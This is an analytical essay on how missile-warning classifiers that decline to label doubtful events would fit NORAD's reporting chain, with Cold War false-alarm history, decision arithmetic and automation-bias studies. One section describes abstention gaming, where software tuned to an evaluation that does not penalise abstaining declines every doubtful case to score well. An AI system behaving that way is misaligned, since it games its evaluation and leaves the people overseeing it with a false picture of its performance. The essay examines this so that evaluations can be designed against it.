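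It is unclear how much the more elaborate methods would add in practice. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, compared nine algorithms and included simple baselines, one of which answers as soon as its confidence passes a threshold. The baselines often did surprisingly well. Renault and colleagues also warned that in 71% of the standard data sets, each sequence had been rescaled using its own overall average and spread, which a real system could not know until the sequence ended. This rescaling can leak information about the future into the early measurements, so accuracy figures from such data may be too high.

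Researchers usually test these algorithms with a penalty for delay that rises linearly, though Renault and colleagues also tried one that rises exponentially. For silo-based missiles, Blair's schedule implies a penalty that stays low until H+17, climbs for five minutes and then levels off. It also implies that delay does harm mainly when the attack is real. Renault and colleagues noted that the penalty may depend on the true label, but they left this dependence out of their notation.

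Most of these systems must answer at the deadline. *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments* (Renault and Cornuéjols, 2026) describes a system that scores "wait" as an option alongside the labels. If "wait" still has the highest score at the last step, the system outputs the label with the next highest score. A designer of warning software could adopt the same rule or let a person decide, but would have to choose between them in advance.

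### Reviewers who answer late

Whether a classifier should defer to an analyst depends on how busy the analyst is. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) modelled a language model that can answer a query itself or send it to a queue of human experts. Sending it takes an expert's time and makes later cases wait longer. In the best policy, the system defers when the expected loss from its own error exceeds the loss from adding one more case to the queue. The loss from adding a case depends on the time left and the backlog, so on a busy shift the system might answer a doubtful case that it would defer on a quiet one.

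Total waiting time grows faster than the number of cases in the queue. In the simplest version of the model, where the experts finish at most one case per round, the expected total waiting time for ten cases is 55 times that for one. A large missile attack would produce many tracks at once, so the queue would be longest when the warning mattered most.

Some of the model's assumptions are too generous for missile warning. In the model, experts are always right, and a late answer carries a larger penalty but still counts, because the experts clear the remaining queue after the last query has arrived. Under launch on warning, an answer that arrives after the deadline is worthless, so a classifier should stop deferring once the time left is shorter than the analyst needs. Saketos and colleagues tested their algorithm in simulations and on mathematical and medical question sets, where no such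 cut-off applies.

They also identified a problem that applies directly to missile warning. The system gets feedback on its answer only when an expert reviews the case. If it becomes overconfident about one kind of case, it stops deferring those cases and no longer gets the feedback that would correct it. Their algorithm uses a worst-case estimate of its own accuracy until enough reviews have come back. In a warning centre, analysts could also check a random sample of the events that the classifier labelled itself.

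### Steps that people can take back

Each answer considered so far has been final. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification*, allowed the system to change its answer later, with a penalty. They contrasted Eisenhower's order for the 1944 landing in France, which nobody could halt once he had given it, with a self-driving car that detects a dark shape 300 metres ahead. The car estimates a 0.8% chance of an obstacle and brakes. At 100 metres its radar detects nothing, and it releases the brake. In their experiments, systems that could revise their answers did significantly better than those that could not, although useful revisions were rare.

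Braking at a 0.8% chance of an obstacle is justified if hitting one is at least 124 times as bad as braking for nothing, since 0.992/0.008 = 124. The same arithmetic applies to warning steps that officers can reverse, such as notifying the president, connecting advisers or sending bombers into the air. If an abstention led the team to report no confidence at H+4, the president would remain uninformed until radar evidence arrived, at least six minutes later on Blair's schedule. If calling the president by mistake is much less harmful than calling too late, the classifier should answer "possible attack" at a low probability and let the radar correct it.

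A missile launch is at the other extreme. If launching on a false alarm is 124 times as bad as losing the silo-based missiles, launching is the better choice only when the probability of attack exceeds 99.2%. In the invented example, satellite and radar detections together raise that probability only to about 99.0%. A detection by that radar raises even odds to 95 to 1, so it can justify a launch only if a mistaken launch is less than 95 times as bad as losing the missiles. If the president thinks it is worse than that, waiting for this one radar cannot change the launch decision, though it can still inform every reversible step.

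Reversible steps also have drawbacks. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* points out that operators become reluctant to declare an emergency after bad experiences with false alarms, and that an enemy could cause such alarms on purpose.

### Bayesian models of attack warning

Analysts have applied this kind of reasoning to nuclear warning since at least the 1980s. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four American policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. For each, their method computes the probabilities of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond, which correspond to a false alarm and a miss. They described the part of the model that covers the survival of American forces after an attack as very crude.

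*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats p as a degree of belief that each sensor signal should revise, and warns that the figures may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. The rules above give the same answer whether a probability of 0.5 summarises thousands of past events or reflects ignorance. The paper raises the question of whether this is prudent when the possible outcome is an accidental nuclear attack.

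The model closest to the deadline calculation above comes from *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018). In it, an intelligence analyst updates the probabilities of several possible stages of a crisis as signals arrive, projects how the crisis might develop, and decides whether to alert a senior official or wait for more signals. Every alert has a cost, and each planned response needs a minimum lead time. An alert that leaves less time than that counts as a failure, as it would under launch on warning.

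Blum and Paté-Cornell applied the model to the weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Japanese fleet's radio silence was quite informative, but American analysts misread it. A classifier's abstention can also be informative. In the earlier invented example, a classifier abstained on 50 of 200 events, 4 of which were missile launches. If all 4 were among the 50, an abstention would raise the probability of a launch from 2% to 8%, and a watch team that treated it as uninformative would be ignoring evidence.

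The US warning system has treated missing data as evidence in a much cruder way. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled how false alarms could lead to an American or Russian launch. They quoted Blair's account that NORAD gave strategic intelligence the same weight as satellites or radars, and that positive signs from any two of the three justified high confidence. In a crisis, when intelligence might already be positive, a false alarm from one sensor could therefore be enough. Blair also wrote that NORAD thought it justified to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a positive sign of attack, for fear of sabotage. If procedures did not distinguish an abstention from an outage, a cautious classifier could add to the apparent evidence for an attack.

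*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* approaches the problem through the costs, using a likelihood ratio test that compares the probability of a signal during an attack with its probability when there is no attack. For the radar in the paper's example, that ratio is 0.95/0.01 = 95. The paper's analysis of past war deaths suggests that the risk from nuclear-scale wars is growing even as such wars become less probable.

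### Probabilities that are wrong

All these rules need probabilities that match actual frequencies, so that about half of the events scored 0.5 are attacks. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on satellite and aerial images from several sensors. A designer of missile-warning software would have no data from real nuclear attacks for setting these thresholds.

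An error in the starting probability carries through the radar check. Suppose the classifier estimates a 50% probability of an attack when the true probability is 2%. After a radar detection, its estimate would rise to 99%, but the true probability would be about 66%, so a third of these radar-confirmed warnings would be false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that the radar's errors are independent of the satellite's. A sunlit cloud might trigger a false alarm from an infrared satellite without affecting a radar. But both can detect a real rocket on a peaceful flight, such as the Norwegian research rocket that set off a serious Russian alarm in 1995. If half of the harmless events were real rockets that the radar also misclassified as an attack, its false-alarm rate would be about 50% instead of 1%. With a loss of 1 for either a false alarm or a missed attack, the expected loss would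 fall only from 0.50 to about 0.28.

Past data may also mislead because, as Renault and Cornuéjols noted, deployed systems rarely face the same conditions as their training data. An adversary makes this worse. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, studied when consulting an expert is worthwhile and found that their goal made sense only if cases arrived at random from a fixed distribution. An adversary could keep choosing cases near the boundary between two labels, so that the system either consulted the expert nearly every time or kept making errors at a constant rate. An enemy who knew how a warning classifier abstained might flood its analysts with such borderline cases.

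### Arrival times and disputed costs

The value of waiting also depends on when the next evidence will arrive. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) estimates how long leaders would have between sufficient evidence of an attack and the last moment to launch. For the United States facing land-based missiles, the most likely figure is 20.25 minutes if one type of sensor is enough and 15.25 minutes if both must agree, so requiring the second type shortens the time by about five minutes. For missiles from a submarine near the coast, the figures are 3.25 minutes and effectively zero, so there is no time to wait for confirmation. These figures come from older analyses that used only unclassified information.

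They also estimate that operators take between one and six minutes on average to resolve a first alarm, most likely 3.5. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 3.5 minutes, about 1% of alarms would still be unresolved after 15.25 minutes and about 40% after 3.25 minutes. Abstaining could therefore amount to choosing the default action in a submarine attack, even if it would do little harm in a land-based one.

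The costs F and M are harder to establish than the times. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that the analyst and the senior official agree on them, and left disagreement for further study. Officials and experts have not agreed on them. A Hudson Institute paper described a policy stalemate between people who want to preserve the deterrent value of nuclear forces and those who want to reduce the risk of accidents. According to a Russia Matters summary of a RAND report, American officials seem to lack any standard way of estimating the likelihood of nuclear war by mistake.

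In the radar example, the ratio of F to M matters more than any property of the classifier. If the designer weights a false alarm ten times as heavily as a miss, the best immediate answer to the satellite report is "no attack", and the system can wait for the radar for more than four minutes past H+17. With the ratio reversed, the best immediate answer to the same report is "attack", and the system can wait only 15 seconds past H+17.

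## Where a flag goes in the reporting chain and who answers for it

When a classifier declines to label an event, the watch team still has to send a confidence report at H+4. None of the three grades in Blair's account (no, medium or high confidence) means that the classifier abstained. Unless somebody decides in advance which grade to report for an abstention, the watch officers will have to choose one in the same three minutes they have for all their other work, and their choice will also determine whether anybody calls the president.

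The scale seems to have changed over time. Marsh's *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985) described a version with two grades, high and low. NORAD's commander reported low confidence when the sensor site and NORAD agreed about a launch but no second type of sensor had detected it, and high confidence once a second type had. If Marsh and Blair were both right, American officers once had a grade for a warning from only one type of sensor, but later no longer had one.

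### Four ways to count an abstention

Officers could count an abstention as no confidence, count it as medium confidence, give it a grade of its own, or show it only to the watch team. The times in the table come from Blair's schedule. The other entries are inferred, because no public procedure covers an abstaining classifier.

| How the flag counts | Time cost | Does the president get a call? | Who now judges the event | If nobody does |
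|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence | None at H+4, but six to eleven minutes if the attack is real | Not before radar detects the missiles, at H+10 to H+15 | Whoever reads the radar data | The event drops out of view, and the result is ride-out |
| Medium confidence | None | Yes, starting at H+4 | The watch team, with the president already on the line | The president reaches H+17 with an open question, and waiting longer means ride-out |
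| A new grade | Depends on the rule that comes with it | Depends on the same rule | The officer whom the rule names | Officers improvise one of the two treatments above |
| Watch team only | Part of the three minutes before H+4 | Only if the team reports medium or high | The watch team | The report is still due, so silence probably counts as no confidence |

Counting an abstention as "no confidence" keeps doubtful events away from the president. It also gives the same label to events the team has examined and found no threat in and events the team cannot judge, which officers would want to keep apart. Using one label does no harm when the event is sunlight on a cloud, but it delays the call to the president when the event is a launch.

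Reporting medium confidence preserves the president's time but turns doubt into a mild alarm. The effect could be stronger in a crisis, when NORAD might read even a sensor outage as a sign of attack. In their model of a crisis between the United States and Russia, Barrett and colleagues treated any unresolved warning conference as such a sign, so an abstention could add to the apparent evidence of attack just by keeping a conference open. Marsh discussed a stricter rule from earlier work by Linn Sennott and colleagues, who defined launch on warning as launching whenever officers cannot call a situation a non-threat, but objected that it did not fully describe how NORAD made decisions.

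A new grade, perhaps "undetermined", would describe an abstention more accurately, but software and people at other command posts would have to recognise that it is not an answer. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by sending a constant filler message. The filler had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and screens at Strategic Air Command showed missiles on their way from submarines. NORAD afterwards gave the filler a separate format that reported only the state of the line. If warning software sent a declined case as a zero, a blank or a low score, a distant command post could likewise mistake it for an assessment.

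Readers would also need to know what to do with the grade. Hayes describes a useful model already followed by crews who warn of shorter-range missiles in a region. When their equipment loses capability for more than two minutes, they must immediately report the outage, its cause and when they expect to recover. An "undetermined" report could likewise give the reason and the next evidence, as in "plume or sunlit cloud, radar due from H+10". Few presidents would have met such a grade before. Chambers and colleagues recommended that warning conferences make military language easier for an elected official to understand, and another technical term would make that harder unless briefers could explain it in a sentence.

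Showing the flag only to the watch team requires no change to the report and resembles what crews did during the Cold War. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director immediately contacted the sensor sites after a launch to check whether it was a threat. The difficulty is finding time for such checks. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional Space Force sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning. New machine-learning tools have cut off his access to the raw sensor data he once used to check alarms. A flag that indicated doubt without supplying anything to resolve it would put a real operator in the same position.

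In 1980, NORAD and three other command posts evaluated warnings. All four received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, but the other three received all other data only after NORAD had processed it. If a flag appeared at one post and the others showed only a blank space, officers at those posts could reasonably take the blank for an all-clear.

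The best arrangement is probably to send the flag and the underlying data to the watch team as soon as the classifier declines, and to let the team use whatever time remains before H+4. If the team still could not tell whether the warning was real, it would report "undetermined", and a rule fixed beforehand would start the steps that officers can reverse. How much time this saves depends on the order in which officers check the warning and call the president.

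### Waiting for radar or calling first

Suppose that officers hold the call to the president until radar has detected the missiles. Blair allowed up to five minutes for reaching the president and connecting advisers, and one minute for the briefing. If radar detects the missiles r minutes after launch, the briefing ends at H + r + 6. The president's decision is due at H+17, so the minutes left for deliberation are

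17 − (r + 6) = 11 − r.

If radar detects the missiles at H+10, the earliest time in Blair's schedule, the briefing ends at H+16 and the president has one minute to decide instead of seven. If radar detects them at H+11, the president has no time to decide. If radar detects them at H+15, the briefing ends at H+21, four minutes after the decision was due. A president who gave the order immediately would get about a fifth of the land-based missiles out of their silos before the first warheads could arrive at H+27. If the president took even one minute to decide, no missiles would get out, so the option to launch on warning has effectively lapsed.

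Faster communications would help only if radar detected the missiles early. If officers reached the president in one minute instead of five, the formula would become 15 − r, which gives five minutes for detection at H+10 but still zero for detection at H+15.

Officers could instead notify the president at H+4 and check the warning in parallel. The president would then keep all seven minutes, from H+10 to H+17, but radar might not confirm the warning until H+15, leaving only two minutes after confirmation. A compromise is to locate the president and assemble the advisers between H+4 and H+9, and delay only the briefing until radar detects the missiles. The table compares the three procedures.

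| Procedure | Deliberation if radar detects at H+10 | Deliberation if radar detects at H+15 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the call until radar detects the missiles | 1 minute | None; the briefing ends four minutes late |
| Assemble the conference, hold the briefing | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| Call and brief at once | 7 minutes, all after radar detection | 7 minutes, the last 2 after radar detection |

The compromise looks good only if the radar data arrives early. It is also less discreet than it appears, because a president whom aides have rushed to a telephone will know something is wrong.

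Waiting looks much less serious in Marsh's older timeline. She estimated that a second type of sensor would detect a land-based missile between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. By her figures, the president would have 20.5 minutes to decide without waiting for that detection and 17.5 minutes after waiting for the latest one. She allowed only three minutes for the launch and about a minute for each warning conference. The radar times matter most. In Blair's schedule, holding the call for a detection at H+5.5 would leave the president 5.5 minutes, and holding it for one at H+9.5 would leave 1.5. How long officers can wait therefore depends on a detection time that outsiders know only to within several minutes.

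For missiles fired by a submarine off the coast, Marsh found that a president who waited for the second sensor would have 2.5 minutes at best and none at worst.

American crews have used both sequences. In the Cold War procedure described in *Defensive Watch*, the lower levels worked in parallel, with the Pentagon's war room opening a conference with NORAD and Strategic Air Command while NORAD's director talked to the sensor sites. At the top, the checking finished before the warning reached the president, though sometimes only just. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that on 9 November 1979 a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with news of a Soviet missile attack. He was about to telephone the president when NORAD's warning proved false.

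Until June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's messages with the data that came directly from the sensors. This check took little time because both sets of data were already at the command post, whereas waiting for radar takes minutes because the data do not exist yet. A rule for abstentions could likewise have officers check any data they already have before they notify anybody, but notify people while they wait for new data.

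Steps taken in parallel can also continue after a warning has been dismissed. During the alarm of 3 June 1980, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the takeoff was part of a sequence that the conference had already started. It did no harm. A president in a parallel sequence would hear the doubt and the response options within the same few minutes, and Chambers and colleagues advised against structuring conferences to press the president for a decision. They also described the opposite failure, in which the system leaves the president unable to order a strike in time when one would have helped. Delaying the call to the president makes this failure more likely but reduces the risk of responding to a false warning.

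### How many events a flag would touch

The rules matter more if ambiguous events are common, as they were during the Cold War. Officers evaluated them in three kinds of conference. Duty officers at the command posts held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but the United States is not known to have held one, according to Barrett and colleagues. Marsh obtained the following counts from NORAD.

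| Year | Display conferences, routine | Display conferences, possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, duty officers held 999 conferences on possible threats. There were six threat assessment conferences, about one for every 167 of these. In effect, the warning system already deferred to people. Sensors and computers reported possible attacks, and officers worked out what they were, about five times a week by 1983.

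The number of calls to the president would depend heavily on how officers treated abstentions. If a classifier had declined to label a tenth of the possible threats in 1983, and officers had counted each abstention as medium confidence, the president would have had about 25 calls that year, or one a fortnight. Under the same rule, a classifier that declined only 0.6% of the 999 cases over seven years would have caused six calls, when the actual number was apparently zero. Today's figures are not public, but Hayes writes that sensors now detect vastly more events, which makes a rule that sends every doubtful case to the president still harder to sustain.

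The four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 had different causes, and a classifier would have helped with only some of them. Hart and Goldwater list them:

- In October 1979 a radar picked up a rocket body in a low, decaying orbit and generated a false report of a launch.
- In November 1979 somebody inadvertently fed simulated attack data into NORAD's computers.
- In March 1980 one of four Soviet submarine missiles, fired in a training exercise, appeared to threaten an unusual area.
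- In June 1980 the faulty chip corrupted NORAD's outgoing messages.

A classifier that read sensor data might have declined to label the rocket body. It could not have flagged the simulated data or the faulty chip, because those errors arose downstream of the sensors. During such an incident it would have reported "no launch" as usual, and officers would have needed to know that this was an answer and not an abstention.

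A flag should also specify which question the classifier abstained on, as the exercise of March 1980 shows. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that launches from the area, near the Kuril Islands, were not unusual. The concern was that one missile's possible impact points included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Nobody doubted that there was a missile. A classifier should classify such an event as a missile with confidence and abstain only on its destination. If the flag did not make that clear, officers could doubt the launch itself.

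The counts are a poor measure of how often the machines were wrong. Marsh said display conferences became more frequent because the military had to test newly deployed, more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had revised the criteria for calling a conference. The absence of threat assessment conferences after 1980 may also be partly due to procedure, since NORAD had probably begun to stop the process whenever the sensor site did not confirm what NORAD's screens showed.

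Sennott and Crissey counted the possible-threat conferences as false alarms and argued that war would follow if one took too long to resolve. A related analysis, *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986), estimated that under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. Marsh objected that Sennott and Crissey's definition of a false alarm did not match NORAD's. They disagreed about how to classify an event that officers had opened but not closed, and anyone evaluating an abstaining classifier from its logs would face the same problem. A cautious classifier would look dangerous if every abstention counted as an error and faultless if none did.

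### Two standards in one instruction

The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed, SI 534-16, sets out what American crews must do with doubtful reports. The command released a redacted copy in November 2018 to the Nautilus Institute, the research group Hayes directs. The instruction sets one standard for strategic warning, which concerns attacks on North America, and another for theatre warning, which concerns shorter-range missiles fired at forces and allies in a region.

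Strategic warning must be timely, accurate, continuous and "unambiguous". Hayes thinks the last requirement is often misleading, "if not delusional", because real information is usually degraded. The requirement is a good reason for a classifier to withhold a doubtful label, since a wrong one would be worse. But a crew that then reported "undetermined" would be sending the kind of ambiguous message the requirement discourages. Officers might therefore report one of the existing grades despite their doubt.

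Theatre warning follows a strategy the military calls "assured" warning. Regional missiles arrive so quickly that commanders want the fastest possible report, even if more reports are false. Because soldiers who take shelter for nothing lose only a few minutes, a theatre classifier should rarely abstain and should output "missile" on fairly weak evidence.

Several of the instruction's more specific rules apply only to theatre warning:

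- In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a missile report. In a crisis or war the site commander may reduce this to one.
- A "false report" is a released report of an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release. The crew must cancel it immediately.
- A "mission failure" is a real event that met the criteria and that the operator did not release.
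- If somebody on a warning conference does not respond when polled, the crew replies "Nothing Heard" and moves on to the next person.

Two-action release protects more against accidental button presses than against errors of judgment. It also gives an operator a chance to notice a flag, but the commander may drop the second press in a crisis, when the flag would matter most. Designers who rely on that press as the human check on a classifier should assume it will sometimes be absent.

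When a theatre classifier declines to label an event, the operator must still decide whether to send a report. Sending nothing is a mission failure if the missile was real and met the release criteria, and sending a report is a false report if there was no missile. The classifier's abstention is not part of either definition. A crew can cancel a false report within moments but cannot recover the warning time lost by staying silent, so an operator who understands this will tend to release. Theatre commanders want this, but the same habit would be dangerous if it carried over into strategic warning.

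Strategic and theatre missile warning share equipment, so practice in one could carry over to the other. The control station at Buckley in Colorado sends satellite data to both, and some of the same units operate both. A single classifier threshold would not suit both, because one set for speed would send doubtful labels into the strategic system, while one set for certainty would leave troops in the theatre without a warning. Separate thresholds would solve this only if the crew knew which kind of event it was dealing with. The instruction treats reporting a theatre missile as the wrong type of event as an error, because different types prompt different actions. If the classifier abstained on the type, the crew would not know which threshold to apply.

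The rule for people who do not respond suggests a sensible way to handle software that does not. The crew records the lack of response and continues, without waiting for an answer or assuming that it would have been agreement.

### Blame for a case that the machine declined

The officials whom Hart and Goldwater questioned agreed that one group of people should judge whether the country is under attack and another should manage the response. The two tasks require different considerations, and both would have to be done under extreme pressure. The senators acknowledged that this view had received little formal study. An abstention that travels up the chain unresolved weakens the separation, because the president must then decide whether the warning is real as well as what to do about it. NORAD's commander would still be formally responsible for the assessment, but the president would have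 made it, if anyone did.

Further down the chain, people may keep responsibility after losing the means to exercise it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

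An abstaining classifier could easily create a moral crumple zone. It would pass the events that were hardest for it to classify, with little time left, to an officer who had handled fewer ordinary events because the software handled those. When the assessment was wrong, the log would record that the software had correctly abstained and that the officer had made the mistake.

Whether that would be unfair depends on what evidence the officer had. In June 1980, officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different indications. Hart and Goldwater credited the human part of the system with preventing any irrevocable reaction. The officers could do this because they had a second source of evidence on another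 screen. Falcone and colleagues' fictional sergeant has no second source, and he asks himself who he is to question the machine. If he got a flag instead of a warning, he would no longer have to contradict the machine, but he would know as little as before.

Blame might also fall differently after an abstention than after a wrong answer. An officer who follows a mistaken label can point to the software, which puts them in a better position than an officer who overrides a correct one. After an abstention there is no label to follow or reject, so the judgment belongs entirely to the officer, who may face less blame than someone who overrode a correct label but more than someone who followed a mistaken one. This reasoning is an analogy with ordinary professional blame, and no public experiment has tested it with a warning crew. Investigators after a real incident might care more about the outcome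 than about what the screen displayed.

### The threshold as a policy choice

Whoever sets the abstention threshold influences all of these cases without being on duty for any of them. According to the instruction, each warning role involves an "adjustable" trade-off between doing the job and issuing anomalous reports, so someone has to adjust it.

Under Chow's rule, a classifier abstains when the probability of attack lies between d/M and 1 − d/F, where d is the cost of abstaining, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Two classifiers with identical sensors and estimates can therefore abstain over different ranges if their designers choose different costs. With d at 0.1 for both, a classifier with F set at 10 and M at 1 abstains between 10% and 99%, while one with F at 1 and M at 10 abstains between 1% and 90%.

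When an event has a 5% probability of being an attack, the classifier whose designer feared false alarms outputs "no attack", and the classifier whose designer feared misses abstains. At 95%, the first abstains and the second outputs "attack". If officers count abstentions as medium confidence, the second designer's threshold leads to the president getting a call about the 5% event. If they count abstentions as no confidence, the first designer's threshold leads to the president getting no call about the 95% event. Neither designer need have intended this, and each could defend the threshold on its own terms. The harm comes from combining one office's threshold with another office's reporting rule.

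Either designer might also have based F on the harm from a mistaken launch. That would be the wrong harm to use at this step, because the classifier's label leads first to a telephone call, which is reversible.

Strategic Command's missile warning functional manager could own the decision on when the classifier abstains. That office is already responsible for strict control of the system's architecture and procedures, partly through boards that approve configuration changes. A threshold approved through that process would have a named owner and an approval date. If a contractor set the threshold while tuning the software for accuracy, it would look like an engineering detail, even though it determines how often a president hears about a possible attack.

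### Abstaining to avoid blame

A flag can also become a way to avoid being penalised for errors. If an evaluation penalises false alarms and misses but not abstentions, then d, the penalty for abstaining, is zero and the band in Chow's rule runs from 0 to 1. The software that scores best under that evaluation declines every case in which it has any doubt. A supplier can drift towards building such software without being dishonest, simply by improving the score specified in its contract.

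One remedy is to calculate how many errors each analyst review prevents, as the invented classifier from the opening section illustrates. When it labeled all 200 events, it made 20 errors. When it passed 50 of the events to an analyst, the two together made 8. Each review therefore prevented an average of 12/50, or 0.24, errors. If the analyst's time, including the chance to examine other events, is worth more than about a quarter of an error per event, the abstentions do more harm than good, however low the classifier's own error rate. Evaluators could calculate this figure for any system, but only if they count the analyst's mistakes together with the machine's.

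Officers would be similarly tempted to report "undetermined", because a report of no confidence or medium confidence can turn out to be wrong and "undetermined" cannot. When the evidence is unclear, the new grade would be the safest one for the team to send, but the person who received it would carry the risk. An expiry time would limit this. For example, "undetermined" might become medium confidence two minutes after the team sends it unless the team has replaced it. The team could then delay its judgment but not avoid it, and anyone reading the report would know what would happen next. Whether the grade should expire into medium or no confidence is again a choice between kinds of error. On the arithmetic above, medium is the better default for a land-based attack, because it starts the call at H+6 and the briefing can still end by H+12, which leaves five minutes.

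If managers penalized the supplier for every flag as though it were a malfunction, the supplier would lower the threshold until the flags disappeared, and the classifier would confidently mislabel some of the cases it would otherwise have flagged.

### What a record of flags can settle

Storing each flag with the time it was raised can, however, make responsibility clearer than it is now. When an ordinary classifier returns a wrong label, investigators have to argue about whether the officer should have doubted it. A stored abstention shows that the software gave no answer, when it declined, who received the case and how long that person had.

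In June 1980 NORAD had to investigate a false alarm without such records. It had not kept track of false messages that its own computers or communications equipment produced, though its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year. It also could not see what it was transmitting to the other command posts. To find the source of the 3 June alarm, its engineers ran the system again in the same configuration. They reproduced the fault on 6 June, and Strategic Air Command's bomber crews went out to start their engines a second time. NORAD then installed a display of its outgoing messages and software to trace each message through its preparation.

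A record can also be used against the wrong person. If it contains only the flag and the officer's response, it will seem to prove that the officer failed despite the machine's warning, making the officer a moral crumple zone. A fair record would include the threshold in force and who approved it, the data the officer could see, the number of other events in the queue, and the minutes left before the report was due. Software can easily store most of this, but suppliers and commands might prefer to leave some of it out.

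Such a record would do little for accountability after a nuclear war, but it would be useful for reviewing possible threats that turn out to be harmless. For nearly all of these, the truth is known within half an hour, when a missile has either landed or not. NORAD's officers examined 255 in 1983 alone, and a command that reviewed its abstentions at that rate would find out within months whether its officers resolved them in time, whether the classifier abstained on the right cases, and whether anyone had begun using the flag to avoid responsibility.

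## Whether people told that the machine abstained become slower, faster or more cautious

The invented example of 200 events assumed that the analyst would get 5 of the 50 declined events wrong whether or not a classifier had looked at them first. Engineers usually make the same assumption when they evaluate abstaining classifiers, because they collect the answers of people and machines separately and then calculate how well the two would have done together. If people respond differently when told that the machine abstained, those calculations are wrong. Researchers have tested this with clinicians and online volunteers, but not publicly with missile-warning crews, and few reported how long people took.

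### Wrong advice against no advice

The main reason to let a classifier abstain is to reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should override it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate on screen. A judgment counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold that matters for DNA testing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, about 7%, participants abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one that matched the AI's. In 29, they corrected a wrong judgment after seeing correct advice. Withholding the AI's wrong estimates would have prevented all 38 errors only if participants had then judged as they did alone.

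*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested how 259 clinicians in nine US states made decisions when told that a model had abstained. The clinicians read case histories from a set of 45 patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. For each of these three conditions, they decided whether to give the standard drug. Every clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, a random half of the clinicians saw the AI's score for every condition, right or wrong. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong score and a few correct ones. The table gives both groups' results for the conditions whose scores the researchers had marked for withholding.

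| | No AI | AI advice shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the AI abstained, unneeded treatments returned to the level of clinicians working alone, but missed treatments stayed as high as they had been with bad advice. Unneeded treatments correspond to false alarms in missile warning, and missed treatments to misses. If the clinicians had only become more reluctant to treat, unneeded treatments should have fallen below that level, 40%. They didn't, so the clinicians seem to have become somewhat worse at telling who needed a drug. They may also have become more reluctant, because false positives in their diagnoses fell slightly below the level without AI.

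The researchers offered two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although they had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe" it was present. Alternatively, the conditions the AI did score may have come to mind more easily and drawn attention away from the one it left blank.

The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the gap between 62% and 55% accuracy was not. The researchers compared each AI group with the cases judged without AI, not with the other AI group. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness might explain part of the difference. The abstention was also better than any real classifier could manage, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and withheld every wrong score.

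A missile-warning classifier would often abstain on part of a question. In the Soviet exercise of March 1980, for example, only one missile's destination was in doubt. If officers reacted as the clinicians did, they would become more likely to overlook whatever the classifier left blank, which in that case was a possible threat to North America. An officer who overlooked it would report no confidence, and nobody would call the president.

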